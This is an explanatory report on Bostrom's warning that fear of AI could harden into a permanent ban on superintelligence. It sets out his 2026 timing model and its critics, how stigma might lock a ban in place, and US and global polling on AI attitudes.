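# The fear that a backlash against AI could end in a permanent ban

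## The warning and who has given it

Most people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence worry that humanity will build it too soon or too carelessly. Since 2023 some of them have also worried that fear of AI could grow until governments permanently ban the most advanced systems, or until stigma has the same effect, and that humanity would then lose whatever those systems could have brought. The argument is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human intellectual work. In this report, "overshoot" means restricting AI so much or for so long that advanced AI never arrives, or arrives only after great needless loss. "Undershoot" means restricting it too little, so that it causes a catastrophe.

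The best-known person to give the warning is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI a serious subject. In November 2023 Bostrom, then director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, told the British online magazine UnHerd that the upsides of AI were enormous and that it would be "tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence". But over the previous year or so he had begun to worry that the growing attention to risk might go too far and end in a "permafrost", in which nobody ever develops it. He said this "still seems unlikely, but less unlikely than it did a year ago".

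Until that year, top-level policymakers had treated the idea that AI might threaten human survival as science fiction, if they had heard of it at all. By the time of the interview, the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety and the White House had issued an executive order on AI. Bostrom thought technical progress was the main cause of the change, because people had seen for themselves how much each version of OpenAI's GPT models improved on the last.

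Bostrom said AI could become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, and then "there may pretty much be a permanent ban on AI". People like to move in herds, Bostrom said, and a stampede to condemn AI could end up "destroying the future". Bostrom gave no numerical estimate and did not say which government or movement would impose the ban.

In the same answers, Bostrom said that concern about AI ought to rise. He said "It's more dangerous than most people have realised" and put the best level of concern at "slightly greater than what we currently have". This is consistent with his warning, since concern can be too low today and still be rising towards a level that is too high. He wanted the public to "reach the optimal level of concern and stop there", but did not explain in the interview how anyone would recognise that level or persuade people to stop at it. Readers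 who accept everything he said could therefore still disagree about whether to keep warning about AI because concern is too low, or to stop because it is rising fast enough without help.

### Why a ban could count as an existential catastrophe

Losing a technology can count as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, under Bostrom's definition, which covers the ways the human story could end prematurely. Besides going extinct, humanity could get "permanently locked into some radically suboptimal state", such as a worldwide surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The collapse of civilisation might not qualify, since another civilisation could rise from the ruins hundreds or thousands of years later. Bostrom told UnHerd that an event must be bad and also have "some sort of indefinite longevity" to count.

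A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity might not meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk if the survivors could rebuild, while a prohibition that killed nobody could. This part of his thinking predates 2023, as his academic papers have listed permanent stagnation alongside extinction since the early 2000s.

Whether a permanent ban on superintelligence would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's future it would close off. Bostrom thinks it would close off nearly all of the best of it, because every route to what he told UnHerd were "really great futures" goes through superintelligence. Someone who thinks people could build an excellent civilisation with ordinary science or narrower AI can agree that a permanent ban would be wasteful and still deny that it would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom did not use that term for a ban in the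 UnHerd interview, only "tragic" and "very bad", but a ban would meet the definition given at the start of the conversation if his premise about great futures is true.

Duration also matters, and it blurs the line between a delay and a permanent ban. If the world decided to wait a thousand years and then build superintelligence, that would be a delay by the definition. But Bostrom doubted that civilisation would stay on track for anything like that long. Humanity might die out some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology, "without even ever getting to at least roll the die with AI". A ban meant to be temporary could thus become permanent because nobody survived to lift it. By comparing AI to a roll of the die, Bostrom also conceded that AI itself might kill everyone.

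### Pause, indefinite pause and permanent ban

People on all sides use "pause" and "ban" loosely, and much of the later disagreement depends on the difference between them. A pause halts the development or deployment of the most capable AI and is meant to end. It may end on a date, as in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, in which the campaigning organisation asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Or it may end when the world passes a stated test, which this report calls an exit condition.

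Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI, has proposed a pause with an exit condition. As Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises it in *Paul Christiano*, AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, Christiano argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the American companies could then not risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The condition is demanding, but the companies can work towards it and security experts can check whether they have met it.

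An indefinite pause has no end date and may or may not last forever. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended one in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira. Tegmark would ban the development of superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. He calls this a ban, but it would end once those conditions were met, so it differs from a prohibition meant to last forever. Bostrom's worry applies to the requirement of public support, since a public that had come to regard AI as shameful would withhold its support whatever scientists had agreed.

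Some proposals also say what should happen if the pause fails. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail because China's leaders are set on racing to superintelligence, Lifland would have the United States resume the work, but as slowly as it can without losing.

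A permanent ban is a halt that nobody ever lifts, and it need not be a law. Bostrom's "pretty much" allows for a de facto ban, in which work stops because no company, funder or politician dares to be associated with it. Christiano, Tegmark and Lifland all propose something that could end, so Bostrom's warning applies to them only if a halt can last longer than its supporters intended. Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay that this could happen with an indefinite pause.

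### How people received the 2023 interview

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, presented the interview as a sign that Bostrom had changed sides. Jordan Chase-Young posted a long transcript of the closing part on social media and suggested in an introduction that Bostrom now regretted the earlier focus on AI's dangers. Louis Anslow announced that Bostrom had "broken ranks". The economist Tyler Cowen shared Chase-Young's post on the blog Marginal Revolution. But the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, among the loudest opponents of AI regulation, replied with a three-letter expression of exasperation.

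Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and thinks the danger of catastrophe is high, went back to the full recording and pointed out that roughly the first four-fifths concerned the dangers of AI. The passage in circulation came from the last fifth. The printed version supports this. Before Read asks about the upsides, Bostrom describes governments that could use AI to work out what each citizen thinks, send each one tailored propaganda and perhaps make themselves impossible to overthrow. Bostrom then discusses the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an arbitrarily powerful AI do what its builders intend, which Bostrom says humanity "might need to get right on the first try". Bostrom also gives a long answer about the risk of mistreating digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. UnHerd had given the recording a title about AI leading to tyranny, so the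 same conversation was reaching the public both as a warning of dictatorship and as an admission that the fears had been overblown.

Mowshowitz also noted that almost everyone who worries about AI already agreed that never building it would be a tragedy, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the field's most pessimistic prominent figure. The new element was Bostrom's judgement that overshoot had become likely enough to think about. Mowshowitz accepted that judgement and added an estimate, which Bostrom had not given. He put the chance that humanity never builds AGI above 1% but probably below 10%, supposing that AGI is not too hard technically and that civilisation does not destroy itself in the next few decades. The warning is therefore about a small probability of a very large loss, as are many arguments for taking AI catastrophe seriously.

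The claim that Bostrom had recanted was wrong, but it had some basis. Mowshowitz granted that Bostrom's emphasis had moved since an older question-and-answer session, in which Bostrom had replied "not any time soon" when asked whether humanity should build such an AI. The impression that he had recanted lasted. When the writer Robert Wright interviewed Bostrom in July 2024 for the NonZero Newsletter (2024), the first topic after the introductions was "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?", and it took up nearly eight minutes.

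### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom had weighed both sides for years before the interview. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) had described superintelligence as a source of political "challenges and opportunities". In later interviews with Adam Ford in 2025, the French newspaper *Le Monde* in May 2026, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in November 2026, Bostrom returned to the question of whether and when to build it.

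The statement that drew most attention in those years, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), modelled the best time to launch superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive today. It found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and favoured moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Unlike the 2023 warning, which rests on the possibility that a delay never ends, this argument would hold even if every pause were certain to end on time, because it rests on the harm to people who would die during the delay.

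In 2023 Bostrom spoke of rolling a die. In the 2026 paper, building superintelligence is "not like playing Russian roulette" and more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient is the present generation, whereas in 2023 Bostrom feared losing the whole human future.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which evaluates outcomes by the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view is based on total value and includes people who may exist later. Bostrom opened the forum version of the paper with a note that an analysis from the impersonal side had been set aside for future work, which "might never get done". Bostrom also told a critic there that the person-affecting stance was not one "I would all-things-considered endorse", though it might form part of a more plausible view. The paper is therefore poor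 evidence of what Bostrom would recommend overall.

Many readers, this time including people who fear AI, took it as a recommendation anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read it as a case for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Mowshowitz, who had defended Bostrom against the accelerationists in 2023, called the paper "highly disappointing" in the newsletter *AI #156 Part 2*.

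Bostrom still argues for caution. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his July 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he said that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, but doubted that companies would manage one voluntarily, given commercial pressure and the rivalry with China. This doubt and the fear of a permanent ban concern different actors, though a world that cannot slow down for a few months does seem unlikely to stop forever. Companies may fail to restrain themselves, and an alarmed public and its government may then force them to stop. A halt imposed in that mood is the kind Bostrom had in mind in 2023.

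### Who else gives the warning, and who does not

The full warning depends on two beliefs, that never having advanced AI would be a disaster and that public fear or an open-ended halt could prevent it permanently. The first belief is common among people who take AI risk seriously, but far fewer, Barnett among them, have argued publicly for the second. The scientist Dan Elton took a position close to Bostrom's in the discussion that followed the UnHerd interview.

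Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is sometimes grouped with them but should not be, because he has called a pause infeasible and so has little reason to fear a permanent one. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be, which is close to Bostrom's outlook. But he also thought that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seemed "inevitable", because powerful market forces drive them, "unless the risks derail everything". On that view, the benefits will mostly come without special effort and the risks are what need work, which was one of his reasons for talking about risks so much. Two years later, in remarks quoted by Lifland, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development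 is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a third kind of argument, that the existential risks of waiting may exceed those of going ahead. This supports Bostrom's view of what is at stake, since it treats a world without advanced AI as dangerous. But the argument would apply equally to a ten-year delay with a guaranteed end, so it is about the danger of delay, whether or not the delay is permanent.

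People who simply want AI sooner are even further from Bostrom, who wants a short pause at the right moment but fears one that nobody can end. In April 2026 a16z republished *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, between Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement. Beside it the firm listed an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". Accelerationists may borrow Bostrom's warning, as they did in 2023, but their position doesn't depend on it, because they would oppose even a short pause that was sure to end.

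## What would be lost if advanced AI were never built

Bostrom's warning matters only if a world without advanced AI would miss out on something large. He has pointed to three possible losses: the lives that better medicine might save, protection from other technologies that could kill everyone, and a human future that might last billions of years. These depend on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others. They also lead to different views of delay. Each year without superintelligence means lives lost among people alive now, but a wait of several centuries matters very little if we count everyone who might ever live and the technology is eventually built.

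### The lives of people alive now

Bostrom writes in the 2026 paper that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. He thinks a superintelligence that did what its makers intended could speed up research enough to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If so, a permanent ban would leave everyone to die of things that medicine could have prevented. Bostrom answers the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

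To work out how much risk this could justify, Bostrom imagines that humanity must either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the world's median age (a little over 30). With it, if all goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live for 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

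Now let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and it beats never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 50% risk of death people can expect 700 years, and at 95% they can expect 70. At 98% they can expect only 28, and would do better without the technology. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, perhaps because nobody could treat ageing itself, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

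Bostrom also allows for life getting better as well as longer. If a year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year before it, the cut-off rises from 97% to almost 99%, and in the 20-year case it doubles to 67%. Matthew Barnett writes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that many economic models imply AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer.

Critics focused on the 97%. In the discussion under the forum version of the paper, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading, since the simple model shows only that launching would lengthen the average life under the stated assumptions. He had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to answer people who claimed or implied that even a modest risk from AI must shorten life expectancy. The arithmetic refutes that claim, but the cut-off depends heavily on the assumptions.

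### What the 97% depends on

The table puts different assumptions into the same inequality. Where it does not credit Bostrom, the inputs are illustrative.

| Assumption | Highest risk of death at which launching beats never launching | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years left without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% | Bostrom |
| The launch adds only 20 years | 33% | Bostrom |
| A launch that kills nobody has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise changes nothing | 77% | Illustration |
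| Ordinary medicine has a 30% chance of giving people 1,400 years anyway | 68% | Illustration |
| Failure means 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the good life is good | 49% | Illustration |
| Each year counts for 3% less than the year before it | 44% | Illustration |
| Only 3,000 people get the longer life | 0.001% | Illustration |

Discounting the future makes more difference than the exact length of the long life. People with pure time preference value a benefit less the later it comes. If m is the yearly risk of death and r the discount rate, a life is worth 1/(m + r) years of present value. At a rate of 3%, the 40-year life is worth about 18 years and the 1,400-year life about 33, which makes the longer life less than twice as good instead of 35 times as good. The cut-off would stay below 46% even if people who survived the launch lived forever. Bostrom's tables are consistent with this.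 At the same discount rate, and with no hope of making AI safer by waiting, he finds that people should launch at a 20% risk and never launch at 50%.

Risk aversion changes the result much less. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less the more they have. Bostrom applies a typical measure of this effect from health economics to the choice between 40 years and 1,400, and it lowers the cut-off only from 97% to about 93%.

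The model also assumes that superintelligence is the only route to a very long life. Several of Bostrom's critics objected that the main analysis assigns no probability to biologists slowing or stopping ageing without it. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer, but said such progress had been slow so far. The objection matters much only if there is a substantial chance of a very large success. If ordinary medicine doubled the 40 years to 80, the cut-off would still be 94%. A commenter on Barnett's essay guessed that a world free of ageing was 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence and at least 1,000 without it, but nobody has a good way to estimate either number.

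Access matters most, because Bostrom's average depends on nearly everyone receiving the treatments. One critic asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, and launching would be worthwhile only if the risk of killing everyone were below about one in 80,000. This case is extreme, since medicines usually get cheaper and a superintelligence might make them very cheap. But the argument still depends partly on politics, because it fails if a small group keeps the benefits while everyone shares the danger.

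Other critics objected that the model scores the worst outcome as zero years of life. One thought that a small group controlling an obedient superintelligence might hold everyone else in permanent servitude, and considered this much worse than everyone dying. Bostrom deliberately sets aside some stranger possibilities, such as digital minds with moral status, but servitude is not one of these. Including it lowers the cut-off, and how much depends on how likely and how bad the servitude would be.

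The deepest disagreement is over what counts as a loss. Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to risky heart surgery, but a patient's children survive a failed operation, whereas a failed launch would kill them too. In his model, each person loses an average of 40 years of life if everyone dies at once, and the end of the human species adds nothing to that loss. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, so a count of healthy years leaves out much of what they care about. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Advocates of a pause also often ask whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

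One commenter reworked Bostrom's model of an AI launch that can be postponed, to measure how much concern for future generations matters. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds that people who care only about their own lifespans should wait about eight months. If they would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the wait becomes 11 years, and they can still expect to live about 1,000 years. So a fairly small concern for people not yet born removes most of the reason to hurry. But people still launch eventually, so the argument about lives lost to delay is stronger against a permanent ban than against a ten-year pause.

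### Protection from other dangers

In 2023 Bostrom gave UnHerd a different reason for wanting AI. He said he would like to have it before some radical revolution in biotechnology. Otherwise humanity might have to survive advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and then superintelligence, and any of the three might kill everyone. If AI came first and people survived it, Bostrom thought it would "handle the biotech and nanotech risks".

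Bostrom gave no numbers, but a simple example illustrates the effect. Suppose AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If AI comes last, humanity survives all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the total risk is 27%. If AI comes first and removes the other two dangers, the total risk is 10%. Even if AI only halved the other two dangers, the total risk would be about 19%.

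This calculation compares building AI first with building it last. Under a permanent ban, humanity would face only the other two technologies, for a total risk of 19%. On these numbers, a ban is safer than building AI last but more dangerous than building it first. Someone who puts the risk from AI above 19% could therefore accept the whole argument and still think humanity more likely to survive under a ban.

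Biotechnology and nanotechnology may pose a continuing risk, whereas that comparison treats them as tests that humanity passes once. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that separates "transition" risk, which people run once when they launch superintelligence, from "state" risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. A state risk of 0.1% a year that some other technology kills everyone would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. This is the best reason to think that a permanent ban would be more dangerous than a long pause, because the risk would keep building up indefinitely under a ban. But the conclusion depends on the real yearly figure, which nobody knows.

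The ordering argument also depends on AI being about as dangerous now as it would be later. Bostrom conceded in the same answer that the matter was "more complicated than that", because people need time to prepare for AI. If launching today carried a 30% risk and launching after the other two technologies carried only 10%, the early launch would be worse, with a total risk of 30% rather than 27%. He also asked listeners to think about which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. A government that wanted AI to come before radical biotechnology could slow biotechnology instead of hurrying AI.

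Governments can also reduce other dangers without superintelligence. They can watch for new pathogens, stockpile vaccines and make companies check orders for synthetic DNA, and none of these measures could kill everyone. Superintelligence should therefore be credited only with the protection it adds to such measures. Suppose that ordinary defences cut the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology to 2% each. Building AI last would then carry a total risk of about 14% instead of 27%, and waiting would be safer if it cut the risk from AI itself from 10% to 6%. One of Bostrom's critics similarly argued that narrower AI systems that helped people to reason and coordinate could deliver ambitious benefits without the autonomy of a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave those systems in use, but the stigma Bostrom described in 2023 attached to AI in general, so a ban that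 grew out of it might remove them too.

The most awkward objection, which Bostrom raises himself in the 2026 paper, is that AI may make biological danger worse before it makes it better. Specialised systems that fall short of AGI could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons, while new medicines would still need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks any dramatic change in the world's death rate around the time AGI becomes possible is more likely to be for the worse. People could not then choose to face the risks of AI before those of biotechnology, because developing AI would bring the biological risks forward. If the approach to superintelligence exposed the world to the full 10% biological risk, going first with AI would carry a total risk of 19%.

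A ban would spare the world this danger if it came before AI could give weapon makers much help. A later ban would leave many people able to use the dangerous systems and nobody able to build the one that might defend against them. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could do harm. It is a particular problem for the policy he prefers, a short pause just before full deployment, because that is also the worst time for a pause to become permanent.

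### The long-run future

Two decades before the UnHerd interview, Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) how many potential lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the galaxies around it. The local supercluster contains about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

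Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should take priority over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and no choice people make now is likely to delay settlement by more than some decades, but an existential catastrophe would lose everything. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Roughly, one percentage point of risk is worth 1% of the whole future, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. By the same reckoning, waiting a century loses one ten-millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than that.

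If humanity needs superintelligence to reach its best futures, as Bostrom told UnHerd, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe and would lose nearly as much as extinction. People often confuse this loss with the cost of delay. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, notes that writers commonly use the phrase for the cost of never expanding into space, though Bostrom coined it for the cost of expanding late. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the larger loss.

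On this view, a pause does little harm only if it is sure to end. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and that a 50-year pause would cut this to 15%. The delay itself would do almost no harm, but any chance of the pause becoming permanent counts almost as heavily as the same chance of extinction. In this example, the pause is worth having as long as that chance is below about 6%. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity would never build AGI, for any reason, between 1% and 10%. That range includes the 6% threshold, but the added risk from any one pause would be smaller.

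People who want long delays have used the same reasoning. Barnett mentions Toby Ord's proposal that humanity should hold a "long reflection" before taking irreversible steps such as building AGI, and William MacAskill's suggestion that it might last a million years. Barnett thinks they lean too hard on Bostrom's essay, which in his reading depends on four assumptions:

- Value rises in direct proportion to resources, so that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
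- Future people can replace present people without moral cost. If everyone alive died painlessly and a different civilisation carried on their work, nothing bad would have happened.
- Delay does not change the worth of the civilisation that eventually spreads into space.
- People should give future benefits the same weight as present ones, however far away they are.

Barnett finds none of the four overwhelmingly convincing, and thinks an argument that needs all of them is weak. His strongest objection is to the third. Many people who fear AI believe that human values are fragile and that a small error in giving them to a machine could ruin the future. But if values are that fragile, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin them too. People who accept the third and also believe values are fragile need to explain why human descendants would keep the right values for that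 long when machines would not.

Bostrom had answered part of this in 2003. He wrote that the conclusion would survive if value rose more slowly than resources, as long as some important part of value kept adding up, and that it could tolerate some discounting of the future. The second claim holds only if the discount rate is very small. At a steady rate of 0.1% a year, anything 10,000 years away counts for less than one part in 20,000, so the galaxies add almost nothing to the total.

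Bostrom had already considered the view that present people are not replaceable. He wrote that on this view, if no one now alive would live to see the settlement of space, human extinction would be a very large disaster but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If there were even a 1% chance that some people now alive would see it, perhaps because medicine had stopped ageing, they would stand to gain so much that speed would matter as well as safety. The 2026 model quantifies this argument.

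Some of Barnett's objections, however, weaken the warning about a permanent ban. If value does not rise in step with resources, or if the far future counts for less, then a long delay does more harm relative to the risk it removes, but a permanent ban also loses less, because much of what it forfeits lies in distant galaxies and millennia. Barnett can still oppose a ban for the sake of people alive now, which is mostly what he does. He also finds it "somewhat paradoxical" for people who care about the far future to promote a regime that might prevent AI forever, though he does not consider that outcome particularly plausible.

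It is also unclear how many people share the concern for distant generations that makes a ban look so ruinous. In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, one participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Habryka thought almost any elected politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive lived out happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on anything for the distant future. These observations are consistent if people care whether humanity continues but care much less how large it becomes. To someone with that view, extinction would be far worse than a permanent ban, and the main loss from the ban would be years of life for people now alive.

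## How public fear could turn into a ban

Humanity would lose these benefits only if somebody stopped advanced AI for good. In 2023 Bostrom did not explain how the stampede against AI that he feared would lead to a law, or why nobody would repeal it. According to The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom and AI Doomers Admit They're Going Too Far*, he still thought a permanent ban was less likely than AI turning against humanity.

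### From worry to a law that nobody repeals

With its gaps filled in, the route from fear to a ban has four steps. First, worry spreads because people take their cue from one another. Someone who has given AI little thought hears that everybody is alarmed and becomes alarmed too, so alarm can spread much further than the evidence justifies. Second, once enough people are alarmed, supporting AI becomes risky. A scientist who praises it looks naive or paid, and a publisher who uses it faces a boycott. Third, politicians compete to oppose AI, and eventually one of them gets a law passed against the most advanced systems. Fourth, the law stays because nobody wants to be the first to call for its repeal, which would mean publicly defending something that respectable people condemn.

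Stigma could make an AI ban harder to undo than ordinary over-regulation. When people argue openly about a law, everyone can see when the majority changes, and voters can undo it. If stigma keeps people from arguing, the law can stay in force even after most legislators privately decide it has served its purpose, because each believes that the others still support it.

Some people who fear AI would welcome part of this. In 2023 one reader of Mowshowitz's post about the interview thought it would be ideal if the political parties competed to avoid looking "soft on AI".

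Every step has to happen for this route to end in a ban, so the whole route is much less likely than any single step. If each step had, say, an even chance of following from the one before, the overall chance would be about 6%. Mowshowitz was especially sceptical of the last step, because he doubted that a culture can lock itself into one position indefinitely. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the same 2023 post, he called it "incredibly hard" to get everyone to pause and just as hard to keep the pause going.

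### A halt by experts and a halt by a movement

By 2026 Bostrom had also claimed, in the paper on optimal timing, that a government moratorium is less likely to last too long, or forever, if it results from "technocratic pragmatics" than if it comes from "a general political anti-AI mobilization that stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence".

The paper does not spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. Officials who halt a project because it failed a particular test know what would let them restart it, and they can do so without much publicity. The members of a mass movement may want different things from a ban. Some want proof of safety, others want their jobs protected, and others think nobody should build such a machine at all. No laboratory result would satisfy all of them, and a politician would have to lift the ban with the movement watching.

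Bostrom's claim that a halt driven by a mass movement would outlast one run by an agency is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it. Mass movements lose interest, while an agency with a legal mandate and a budget can go on refusing permits for decades after the public has forgotten why. Nuclear power and human cloning are the usual test cases for which kind of halt lasts longer. Bostrom partly concedes the point about agencies at the end of the paper, where he warns that stigma and bureaucracy together could harden into "permanent relinquishment".

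The two origins are also hard to separate, as events in September 2026 showed. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned of an existential threat. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" and worrying that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Cerf (2026) wrote in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with the machine-learning pioneer, that alarmism had become "the dominant discourse in just a few weeks". The alarm began with insiders, presumably the people Bostrom would want running a technocratic pause, and the public took it up almost at once.

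Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, takes the view that acknowledging AI's dangers makes the public more anxious. If Gardels is right, experts who ask for a short, careful slowdown may help create a movement that would make it neither short nor careful. They could avoid this only by keeping quiet about a danger they believe in.

### Fear of AI and anger at AI

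In the May 2026 interview with *Le Monde*, Bostrom distinguished concern about safety from anger over lost jobs or low-quality AI-generated content. Better safety research can ease the fear that AI will escape control, but it doesn't help someone who objects because AI took their job. A safe, reliable system would probably take more jobs than a dangerous one. A ban based on anger over jobs or content could therefore continue even after the safety problems it was meant to address had been solved.

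Much of the American public's dislike is of this second kind. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten adults in a Bentley University and Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, while 6% expected it to increase them. In a Politico poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. Even when the question was about catastrophe, 52% of Americans in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

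Mowshowitz had a related fear in 2023. He worried that the public would be concerned about the wrong things, and that the resulting rules would take away ordinary, useful applications while letting companies develop frontier models (the most capable ones) as fast as they could. He added that some accelerationists lobby for this. People would lose much of the benefit of AI and keep most of the danger. It is easy to imagine voters demanding rules for the AI they meet in schools, in call centres and in the pictures on their phones, but not for training runs, which very few of them will ever see.

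Rules aimed at everyday grievances can also slow the development of advanced AI. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centres and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably delay superintelligence a little, even though their supporters propose them for other reasons. Because nobody thinks of these rules as a pause, they set no conditions for ending the delay.

However, these grievances have cheaper remedies than a ban. Governments can compensate workers who lose their jobs, and AI companies can pay for their own power stations.

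### Whether worry is spreading like a stampede

If public fear were becoming a stampede, surveys should show concern that keeps rising. The longest series, in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), tracks how Americans feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year Bostrom gave his warning. It then leveled off, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, while AI became much more capable. The jump in 2023 looks like the start of a stampede, but the plateau does not, and a forecast that extended the rise from 2022 to 2023 would have been badly wrong.

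Public opinion has also moved in both directions. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, and reached nearly half among people aged 18 to 29. Despite this decline, the earlier improvement suggests that AI's bad reputation is not yet permanent.

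Most of these surveys came before the September alarm, which affected some answers but not others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The alarm seems not to have affected how most people judge AI's effect on their own lives. Quinnipiac found almost no change in those judgments between March and September, when 53% expected more harm than good and 34% more good than harm.

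Americans are also gloomier about AI than much of the world. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans think AI's current effect on society is mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive in every one. But in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A backlash confined to the West could still produce Western bans, but a permanent ban, Bostrom's "permafrost", would need nearly everyone to join.

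### "Too fast" is a long way from "never"

Supporters of a pause and accelerationists both cite polls in which most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The best known is by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The centre interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The Associated Press's account, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), gives 27% for "about right".

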